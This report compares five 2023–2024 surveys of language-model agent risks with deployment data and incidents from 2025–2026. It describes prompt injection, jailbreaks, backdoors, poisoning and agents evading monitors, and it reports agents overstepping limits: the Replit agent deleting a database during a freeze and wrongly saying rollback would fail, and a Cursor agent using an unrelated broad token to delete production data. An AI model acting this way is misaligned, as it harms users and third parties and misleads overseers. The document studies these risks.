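# Risks of language model agents: what the 2023–2024 surveys listed and what happened in deployment in 2025–2026

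## What the surveys listed, and how to tell whether a risk materialized

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. A language model agent, or simply an agent, is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and has some freedom to decide the steps itself. A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can operate, such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a database. An agent can send an email or delete a file before anyone has looked, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

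Researchers began listing what might go wrong with agents in 2023 and 2024, when people still used language models mostly for search and conversation. Agents came into wide use in 2025 and 2026. They included agents that write and run software, agents that operate a browser or a whole desktop, and personal assistants that stay switched on. Five surveys from the earlier period give a fair picture of what specialists worried about, and we can now compare those worries with what happened. The comparison needs some care because the surveys do not all use "risk", or even "agent", in the same sense.

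### One task through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to share confidential engineering notes with a colleague so that the two can edit them together. This example, from the agent security survey *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), illustrates how an agent works.

The software around the model first assembles one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any context the software has fetched from memory or outside sources. The model reads all of it and makes a plan, for example to find the notes, find the colleague's address, and grant editing access. It then writes a call to a tool, such as a file search with the document's name filled in. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next call, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer to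 the user.

On the second turn, the user forgets to give the colleague's email address. The agent could look it up in an address book or ask the user. In the example, it instead makes up an address from the colleague's name and gives that address access to the notes.

Nobody attacked this agent, and every part of the loop worked. A chatbot that made the same factual error would have printed a wrong address, which the user might have noticed.

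Deng and colleagues classify this failure as hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently. The case comes from ToolEmu, a test environment by Ruan and colleagues in which a second language model simulates the tools, so no real notes were affected. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites the same research as evidence that agents fill gaps in users' instructions with bad assumptions. Both descriptions are right, but anyone who counts confirmed risks by matching incidents to headings will get a different tally from each survey, so it matters exactly what each heading covers.

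### What the alignment researchers listed

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Two of the five surveys belong to it, at least loosely. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wrote for a June 2023 conference on fairness and accountability, and they declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They treated agency as a matter of degree and named four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

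- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal when nobody has spelled out how;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

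Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers and writes up the findings. A more agentic system does all of this once it is given the topic. The user no longer needs to say which papers are relevant and, they add, would not be able to. Having the system choose the papers saves the user work but also reduces the user's control over the review.

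The harms the paper lists are mostly large and slow. The first category is systemic and delayed harms, such as those from a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped to raise housing costs across the United States. The second is collective disempowerment, in which people could hand more and more decisions to machines, or power could gather in the hands of the few who build them. The third, harms "yet to be identified", includes reward hacking (a system scores well on its measure in a way its designers never wanted) and instrumental goals (aims such as getting money, which help with almost any other aim). Few of these harms are events with a date and a victim, so they are hard to look for in incident reports. The paper also covers more than language models. Its examples include the recommendation systems of YouTube and Facebook as well as AutoGPT and ChatGPT's plug-ins.

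Anwar and colleagues, a group of about forty, published their survey in September 2024. It sets out 18 challenges for the safety of language models in general, with more than 200 research questions, and two of the 18 concern agents. A coding assistant that only suggests code is not an agent in their sense. GPT-Engineer, a program that writes code and then executes it, is. Under the title "Agentic LLMs Pose Novel Risks" they listed five challenges:

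- Agents may be lifelong learners. Feedback and stored memories can change an agent's behavior after release, and it is unclear how anyone would ensure that it stays safe.
- Natural language underspecifies goals. Users rarely say everything they want, least of all what the agent should leave alone, so an agent may complete the task and damage something else on the way.
- Goal-directedness gives an incentive for undesirable behavior, such as deception, self-preservation and power-seeking.
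- Oversight and monitoring are difficult. Human reviewers have biases and can only judge work they could do themselves, and a misaligned agent might work around an automated monitor.
- Affordances bring risks of their own. An affordance is an ability to act that someone gives an agent, for instance to browse the web, move physical objects, write new tools or start copies of itself. Each one widens the area in which a mistake can do damage.

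Chan and colleagues use "underspecification" to mean a system's ability to carry out a task without having every step explained, which is useful because avoiding that explanation is the point of delegating. Anwar and colleagues use the word for a defect in the request, a gap in the user's instructions that the agent must fill with its own assumption. Incidents can bear only on this second sense.

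Their other agent challenge starts from the game theory lesson that parties who each decide well for themselves can still leave everyone worse off. It also has five parts. Nobody knew how training a model on its own shapes its behavior among other agents. Agents that share a model or a component may fail in the same way (correlated failure). Groups of agents may do things that none of them could do alone (emergent functionality). Agents may collude, perhaps through messages hidden in innocent-looking text. And it was unclear how much of the older research on groups of learning machines applies to language models. The entries about training and older research are gaps in knowledge, which may or may not close, so it would be a mistake to score them as dangers that failed to appear.

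In their chapter on security, they also wrote that a language model's input has no robust privilege levels. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one stream in which "everything is just text", and any part of it can in principle influence everything the model writes. This allows indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a third party plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. If the engineering notes had contained a sentence telling the reader to forward the whole folder to an outside address, nothing in the model's input would have reliably marked that sentence as part of a document rather than an order.

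### What the security researchers listed

Deng and colleagues reviewed papers from January 2022 to April 2024 and arranged them around four "knowledge gaps".

The first gap is the unpredictability of multi-step user inputs, which can be vague or malicious. Malicious inputs include jailbreaks, which are users' tricks for getting a model past its own restrictions. The second gap is complexity in internal executions, where much of what happens between request and answer is hard to observe. It covers hallucination, misalignment, faulty plans, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker has trained into a model. It also covers threats from tools, both in the traffic between agent and tool and in tools that are themselves malicious or vulnerable. The third gap is the variability of operational environments, which range from simulations and test servers to physical machinery. The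 last gap is interactions with untrusted external entities, which include other agents and the agent's memory. One example is Morris II, a worm that researchers designed to copy malicious input from agent to agent.

In a survey that first appeared in July 2024, He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent*, sorted the threats by origin. Some an agent inherits from its language model. These include technical vulnerabilities (hallucination, misunderstanding, and "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as developers train it on new ones) and deliberate attacks (jailbreaking, prompt injection, extracting private data, and inferring whose data went into the training). Others are specific to agents, and here they named three:

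- knowledge poisoning: an attacker puts false or harmful material into the training data or into the store of information that the agent consults;
- functional manipulation: the attacker diverts the agent's intermediate steps, for example by getting it to pass private data to an untrusted tool;
- output manipulation: the attacker interferes with the agent's reasoning so that it produces a result of the attacker's choosing.

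The survey then traces the effects on humans, on the environment and on other agents. Most of its case studies take place in a virtual town. In one, a shop assistant called Eva, working from poisoned data, tells a customer to mix toilet cleaner with disinfectant. These stories are fictional examples of the categories, so they don't count as incidents. The survey's definition of an agent is also the loosest of the five and includes chatbots designed for crime, such as FraudGPT and WormGPT.

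*Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues), the last of the surveys, appeared in November 2024. It criticizes the scheme of Deng and colleagues because threats can span more than one stage of an agent's work. An attacker can hijack an agent's goal through the user's message or through an outside database, but a scheme built on stages must place that threat under only one. The criticism is fair, since Deng and colleagues name indirect prompt injection as an example of the problem with untrusted external entities but discuss it under the unpredictability of user inputs.

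To get round this, Gan and colleagues classified each threat by its source and by its type. The source can be a problematic input, a flaw in the model, or a combination of the two. The type is security and safety, privacy, or ethics. Ten threats fill the scheme:

- from problematic inputs: adversarial examples (small changes to an input that make a model err), goal hijacking, prompt leakage, model extraction and jailbreaking;
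- from model flaws: hallucination, memorization and bias;
- from a combination: backdoors and privacy leakage.

They also marked which of these threats researchers had studied in connection with six features of agents: the language model as controller, inputs and outputs in several media, inputs from several sources, many rounds of interaction, memory, and tool use. Goal hijacking is the only threat marked for all six. Hallucination is not marked for tool use, although the made-up email address was a hallucination that led to a tool call.

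The table compares the five lists. Where a plain "yes" would be inexact, the entry describes the form in which the risk appears.

| Risk | Chan and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | He and colleagues | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the user's instructions | as a trait of agency | yes | yes | as misunderstanding | no |
| Deception or power-seeking in pursuit of a goal | yes | yes | mainly between competing agents | as trained-in deception | as a backdoor |
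| Difficulty of oversight | in part | yes | yes | no | no |
| Instructions planted in content | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trouble with memory | no | drift over time | poisoning, leaks | poisoning | poisoning, leaks |
| Harm through tools | as directness of impact | as affordances | yes | yes | yes |
| Malicious add-ons | no | no | yes | yes | in part |
| Several agents together | no | five entries | yes | yes | in passing |
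| Slow harm to society | yes | in other chapters | in passing | misinformation | bias |

The security surveys differ from the alignment surveys mainly in describing failures that begin with an adversary. In the alignment surveys, the typical failure begins with an ordinary user and a system that pursues the task it received. In Deng and colleagues' table of the literature, most entries in the threat model column are "malicious user".

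The security surveys covered failures without an attacker, but tended to describe them as wrong statements rather than wrong actions. In Gan and colleagues' scheme, the category for harmless inputs and a faulty model includes hallucination, memorization and bias, but not actions such as deleting a file. Deng and colleagues went further than the other two security surveys. They described small planning mistakes that grow from step to step, and agents that run risky commands because they have more permissions than the job requires. The alignment surveys discussed what an agent might do with a tool, but included little about who had supplied it.

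Some of the five lists share authors or sources, so a risk that appears on several of them has weaker support than it seems. Alan Chan, Lauro Langosco, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger co-wrote both alignment surveys. Three of the four surveys from 2024 draw on the same 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues for indirect prompt injection.

### What kind of claim a list makes

It is tempting to read these papers as forecasts and to mark them right or wrong. For the most part they were not forecasts.

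In their research agenda, Anwar and colleagues called a challenge foundational if it would be very difficult to assure the safety of language models without overcoming it. They preferred problems that were unambiguous, ready for research, and relevant to current or forthcoming models, and they deliberately left speculative problems to other authors, whom they named. They also said that progress might solve or sidestep some of the challenges, that others might change form, and that the list was not exhaustive. So if agents in 2026 cause a kind of harm that is absent from the list, that is not a failed prediction.

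The same caution applies to entries that never came true. No observation could refute the heading "LLM-agents May Be Lifelong Learners", and some of the headings can be neither confirmed nor refuted. The claims beneath the headings are easier to test. One is that model input has no robust privilege levels. This claim describes how the systems of 2024 worked, and engineers could have made it false since. Another is that agents do not reliably cope with gaps in their instructions, which the behavior of deployed agents can confirm or contradict.

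Chan and colleagues wanted people to anticipate harms in order to prevent them, and they insisted that handing decisions to machines was a choice and not inevitable. They did make one prediction, that the remaining barriers to more agentic systems would fall or that companies would ignore them under pressure to deploy. Usage figures can settle this, since it is a prediction about adoption.

The three security surveys review published literature, so their entries reflect which threats researchers had studied. A mark in the grid of Gan and colleagues, for example, means that a study of that threat exists. In many cases, then, someone had already carried out the attack in a test before the survey appeared, and the remaining question is whether it ever happened outside tests. A threat may be missing only because no paper on it had come out by the survey's cut-off, which was April 2024 for Deng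 and colleagues.

### Four grades of evidence, and a rule for matching

Since the lists mix things already shown in tests with things their authors merely feared, "it happened" is too coarse a verdict. Public evidence about a risk falls into four grades:

1. Realized harm: a real party suffered a documented consequence, such as lost data or lost money.
2. Seen in deployment: the behavior or the attack occurred in real use, but nobody has documented any harm from it.
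3. Demonstrated only: someone has shown it in a test or a proof of concept.
4. No public evidence: neither use nor tests have shown it in the public record.

Grades 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart, because researchers often try their attacks on commercial products. A proof of concept against a live product stays at grade 3. He et al. describe one from the website Embracethered, in which a custom ChatGPT agent asked its users for information and secretly sent it to an outside server. The product was real, but they report no victims, so the case shows only that such an attack was possible.

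The grades don't measure how often a problem occurs or how severe it is. They are based only on public evidence, and companies that run agents hold records that outsiders never see. A risk at grade 4 may therefore never have materialized, or may have done so without being publicly reported.

A grade alone does not connect an incident to a survey. A listed risk counts as confirmed only if the mechanism matches as well as the outcome. For example, an agent might delete a company's database for any of four reasons: the user did not say that the database mattered, and the agent assumed that it did not; the user did say so, and the agent knowingly deleted it anyway; a stranger planted the command in a file that the agent read; or the deletion tool had an ordinary bug. The company loses the same data in all four cases, but only the first confirms what Anwar and colleagues wrote about underspecified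 goals. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Anwar and colleagues suggested that agents should ask clarifying questions, which would help in the first case but would not stop a planted command.

The rule also excludes evidence from systems other than language model agents. Anwar and colleagues point to real cases of collusion between fairly simple AI systems. Those cases are a good reason to take collusion seriously, but they do not confirm the specific worry that language model agents might coordinate in plain words or through hidden messages.

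Mechanisms are hard to establish. Incident reports are often short, and an agent's written reasoning, if anyone kept it, may not reflect what produced the action, a problem to which Anwar and colleagues devote a section. A rule that requires the mechanism to match will therefore miss some true confirmations. When the record shows the outcome but not the cause, the incident keeps its grade as an event, and the question of which listed risk it belongs to stays open. Matching on outcomes alone would be worse, because headings as broad as "misunderstanding" or harms "yet to be identified" would then fit almost any bad outcome for an agent's user.

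The made-up email address shows how the two conditions work together. The tools were simulated, so the case is grade 3. The user didn't provide an address and the agent invented one, so the mechanism fits both underspecified goals and hallucination. If the agent had taken the address from a line that an outsider had inserted into the notes, the notes would still have gone to the wrong person, but the case would have been evidence for prompt injection instead of the other two risks.

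## How agents were deployed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the agents the surveys discussed were research projects and hobbyists' programs from 2023. Besides GPT-Engineer, they included Voyager, which played Minecraft by writing small programs for tasks such as mining and saving the programs that worked. Generative Agents simulated a town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a record of the character's past. ChatGPT's plug-ins did reach ordinary users, but a plug-in usually connected the chatbot to a single service, such as a travel site, while the user followed the conversation.

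Few of the agents in the 2023–2024 surveys could affect anything important. When Voyager planned badly, it lost items in Minecraft. An agent in 2026 may work in a company's code or its owner's mailbox, where a similar planning error can do far more harm. The amount of harm depends on what the agent can read, what it can change and who is monitoring it.

### Four kinds of agent

Coding agents were the first to spread widely. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April with Codex, at first only as a command-line program. A coding agent usually works in a project folder on the developer's machine. It can read the source code and any passwords or access keys stored beside it, edit files, install software and run commands. Those commands may reach whatever the developer's account can reach, including live databases. The developer is normally at the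 keyboard, and Claude Code's default settings require approval of each action. Code is easy to check because developers can test it and compare versions before release, but restoring an old version of a file does not undo a command that has already run on a live system.

Computer-use agents operate the same screens as people. The model receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic offered this ability to developers in October 2024, and OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, applied it to a browser running on OpenAI's servers. Perplexity's Comet (July 2025) and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas (October 2025) then put an agent inside the user's own browser. There the agent can read pages, including those behind the user's logins, and can click to send messages or buy things. Much of what it reads was written by strangers. Users can watch the agent work, but there is little point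 in delegating a task if they have to watch all of it.

Workplace assistants read company data. Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot to large companies in November 2023, before four of the five surveys appeared. It searches the emails, chats and documents that an employee has permission to open, and answers questions from them. In this basic form it changes little, because the employee decides what to do with the answer, but the employee does not see everything that went into it. Later assistants can also take actions, such as Anthropic's Cowork, released in January 2026, which can create and rewrite files in a folder the user gives it access to.

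Standing personal agents run continuously. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source program. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, originally under a different name, and it spread widely in early 2026. The owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and sends it messages through a messaging app. What it can read and change depends on what the owner connects, which may include email, a calendar, a browser and the command line. It keeps notes between conversations and runs at intervals to check for tasks, so it is unsupervised much of the time.

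### Who uses agents, and for what

The best usage figures come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic and OpenAI use language models to classify users' requests, so that researchers need not read the messages, and publish only totals. The samples are very large, but outsiders cannot check the classifications.

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly use of Codex had grown more than fivefold since January. The study compared people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI staff. In the table, output means the text the models generated across Codex and ChatGPT.

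| Measure, June 2026 | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Share of output that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

A small minority of customers accounted for much of the output. OpenAI's staff are unusual users because they have no usage limits and are strongly encouraged to use the product. Their use has kept growing. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued the researchers' usage at the prices that outside customers pay.

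These figures bear out Chan and colleagues' forecast about adoption, though usage data cannot show whether the barriers fell or companies ignored them.

Agents were less widely used outside software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) includes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API other companies use to build on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sample counts calls rather than agents, so it exaggerates coding's share, since one coding task can involve many file edits.

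Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent on writing documents and analyzing data roughly doubled, from 10% to 20%. The share spent running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

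Codex use also spread beyond developers. About a fifth of its users in June were non-developer knowledge workers, and OpenAI reported that the number of non-developers on business plans had grown 189-fold since August 2025, which implies that the initial number was very small. Johnston and colleagues found that, among legal staff at customer companies, the average user still got only 1.9% of their output from Codex.

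People use browser agents differently. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which early users of Perplexity's agent turned to it for productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on each turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

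The figure rose steadily and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this to mean that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. Turn length is a rough measure of independence, since a faster model finishes the same work in less time.

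A short turn can still contain many unsupervised choices. For the June study, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Messages from people who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

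Johnston and colleagues added up the time each person's Codex agents were active in a day. On June 11, 2026, the total for the median OpenAI employee was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours, which can exceed 24 because each agent's time is counted separately when several run at once. These daily totals are not comparable with the length of a single Claude Code turn.

None of these duration figures cover unattended runs, which matter most for the question of supervision. Both Claude Code studies cover only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use missing from the June study is substantial. Johnston and colleagues also excluded jobs that run from a script. The tool-call sample includes unattended agents, but Anthropic cannot link separate calls into sessions. It is therefore not known how long agents work when nobody is present.

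That sample gives some idea of what such agents do, such as watching a mailbox for urgent messages, sending meeting reminders and running regular status checks. On a ten-point scale, Claude rated these groups of calls between 7.5 and 8 for autonomy and below 2 for risk. The ratings apply to single calls, so this method cannot detect damage done through a sequence of calls, which is how a standing agent is more likely to cause harm.

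### What a time horizon measures

People often cite a much larger number for how long agents can work, the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example used in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, which had originally shown that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every four months. The update added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations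 that models designed.

A horizon of nearly five hours does not mean that the model runs for five hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a logistic curve that relates this human time to the model's chance of success. With *t* for the human time, the curve has the form

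*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If β were 1, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to an hour and a quarter. The model's own running time does not enter the formula, so a model could finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes and receive the same score.

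The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

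Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, nearly five hours of human work, with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, about 42 minutes of machine time. It concedes that the figures are not directly comparable, but still suggests that models could handle more independence than users give them. The gap is no evidence for that, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's internal data is better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

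Test tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success and put the METR-style figure at 33 times the one implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one implied by Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from another index of model ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but OpenAI's own results also show a gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

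The main limitation of horizons for judging risk is that they measure only success and failure, so an agent that gives up gets the same score as one that wrecks the project. Longer horizons matter because they encourage people to delegate more, and there is evidence that people have done so. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each Codex request. The share of sampled personal users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These figures count requests whether or not Codex completed them.

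### Which of the surveys' assumptions held

The assumption about tools proved completely correct. Anwar and colleagues distinguished agents from assistants by their ability to run code, which is now an ordinary feature of coding products.

Deployed agents had narrower autonomy than AutoGPT had led people to expect. AutoGPT took a broad goal and worked out the subtasks itself, whereas users of Claude Code mostly do the planning and delegate the execution. This division of work still fits Chan and colleagues' example of the literature review.

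In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because the classifier sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where there is more to check. Experienced users more often let Claude Code run without approving each step.

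The surveys' assumptions about users have held up worst. The table by Deng and colleagues focuses mainly on malicious users, which makes sense for a public chatbot whose owner has something to protect from visitors. But the owner of a coding agent or personal assistant is usually also its user, and the agent works with that person's files and accounts. Such a user has little to gain by attacking the agent but can lose a lot if it makes a mistake or follows someone else's instructions.

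## Destructive actions with no attacker involved

An agent with access to live files and accounts can destroy them through an ordinary mistake. The alignment surveys predicted this, and Anwar and colleagues described most explicitly how it would happen.

### The argument from unstated limits

The survey starts with how people give agents goals. In older machine learning research, engineers often wrote the goal by hand as a numerical function. Ordinary language can express more, but people leave out what they expect the listener to know. Someone who asks for a tidier folder rarely adds that the tax records in it must be kept. The survey connects this with the frame problem, a classic AI problem of how to represent everything an action does not change without listing each item.

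When instructions leave a limit unstated and the agent makes a wrong assumption about it, the agent can cause what researchers call a negative side effect, meaning unwanted damage done while completing the task. This can happen without an attacker, and even with a capable model. In the best-known incident, however, the limit was stated, so this explanation does not apply.

In 2023 the main evidence that agents could do damage without an attacker was ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulated the tools. Ruan and colleagues wrote test cases in which a user's request left out something important and nobody was attacking the agent. In one version, the simulating model also set up circumstances in which a careless action would do damage. Another model then graded the record for risky actions. The benchmark had 144 cases and 36 sets of tools. GPT-4 failed in about 39% of the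 cases. The safest agent tested was GPT-4 with the safety requirements spelled out in its prompt, which failed in 23.9%.

These failure rates come from cases the researchers designed to provoke failure, so they do not show how often agents went wrong in normal use. The grading was also imperfect. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged could really happen. Anwar and colleagues added that simulated tools may hide some risks because they do not fully reproduce real ones. Some of the later damage did depend on obscure properties of real systems, such as which backups are erased by a deletion.

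### Replit: the user had stated the limit

Replit is a service on which users describe the software they want and an agent builds and runs it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it and posting about his tests. By his account, the agent was under a freeze that barred it from changing anything without permission. After some of its database queries came back empty, it ran a command that alters a database's structure. This wiped the live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

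*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report by Replit's agent that it "deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". The agent also wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

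The outcome is the side effect that the surveys predicted, but the explanation doesn't fit, because Lemkin had said what must not change. The agent's report describes the freeze as covering actions as well as code, so it is hard to argue that "freeze", which programmers use for a halt to code changes, left open whether data was covered. Under the rule that the mechanism must match, the Replit incident does not confirm what Anwar and colleagues wrote about underspecified goals.

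It is unknown why the agent did not follow the instruction. It wrote afterwards that it had "panicked" at the empty queries. This is poor evidence of what caused the command, because a language model will produce such an explanation when a user demands one, and it was trained on many human apologies.

A software bug can also make an agent ignore an explicit instruction. In December 2025, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything. To the user, this would look much like what happened to Lemkin.

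### PocketOS: a wrong guess and a powerful token

Jer Crane mentions the Cursor bug in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long complaint about a much more damaging case. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. He wrote that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 destroyed the company's production data on Friday, April 24, 2026.

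The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and according to Crane the deletion took nine seconds.

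The agent used a Railway token, although published accounts disagree about the credential. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Both parties involved describe a Railway token instead. Crane says PocketOS had made it for adding and removing web domains. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it was stored on the user's machine and valid for the whole account. Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce the same request, which went to Railway's own interface, where an AWS key would not have worked.

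Crane and Abdelwahab disagree over who was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Deng and colleagues had warned about agents with more permissions than the job needs, and PocketOS is also a clear case of that.

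PocketOS got its data back, although many headlines said the backups were gone for good and Crane believed this at first. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept copies offsite. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a 30-hour outage and a recovery two days later, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the data was back. Until then, the newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The lasting harm was therefore the disruption and the emergency work, much of which fell on small firms that had never used the agent.

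Crane describes the case as an agent breaking its safety rules, and the agent listed the rules it had broken in its written answer to Crane's questions. One of those rules did not clearly apply, because it forbids destructive commands in Git, the program that stores a project's past versions, and deleting a storage volume is not a Git command. A sensible colleague would have applied the rule to the volume too, but only by inferring an intention the rule does not state. Nobody had told the agent that this volume had to be kept, and by its own account it had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging.

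That is close to what Anwar and colleagues described, but it is not a pure example, because the agent also had an explicit rule never to guess. It is hard to see how an agent could follow that rule strictly, since every instruction leaves something out.

### 48,000 files: a bug in a cleanup script

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer. The project analyzed historical data on stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent had been told to repair and test copies of the files and leave the original working environment alone, and that the first ten of eleven repair tasks went without trouble.

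The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. An existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old one first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to other locations on the disk. These led to the developer's working files. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there, instead of deleting only the junctions themselves.

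The log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror. The agent then wrote to the developer, Craig, telling him to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The script had also damaged the local Git history, which could still list thousands of file names but no longer held their contents. Craig had no current copy on a remote server.

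The agent tried to delete a disposable copy, as the task required, but its code was wrong. No limit was missing, and nothing suggests that the agent disregarded one. Programmers made technical errors like this long before agents existed. In 2015, a script in the Linux version of Steam, a games store, could erase a user's files when a variable that should have held a folder's name was empty.

The evidence for this account is limited to a single Reddit post. The developer or a moderator had removed it by the time TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed how much was lost.

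Similar reports exist for other products, though. One user in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, on OpenAI's forum, told Codex to delete unneeded files in a project folder. It began deleting the whole C: drive, and the user noticed only when error messages appeared about files that Windows would not let it remove. Another Codex user's analysis, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, traces the loss of a workspace to a command that passed through several programs in turn, one of which probably dropped the name of the folder to delete. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes a third case to a clash between variables.

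### Sorting the incidents

The three main cases involve different failures. The main problem in the PocketOS case was that nobody had stated a limit. In the Replit case, it was that the agent broke a limit the user had stated, and in the case of the 48,000 files, it was that code did something other than what it was meant to do. Two smaller incidents fall into the same categories.

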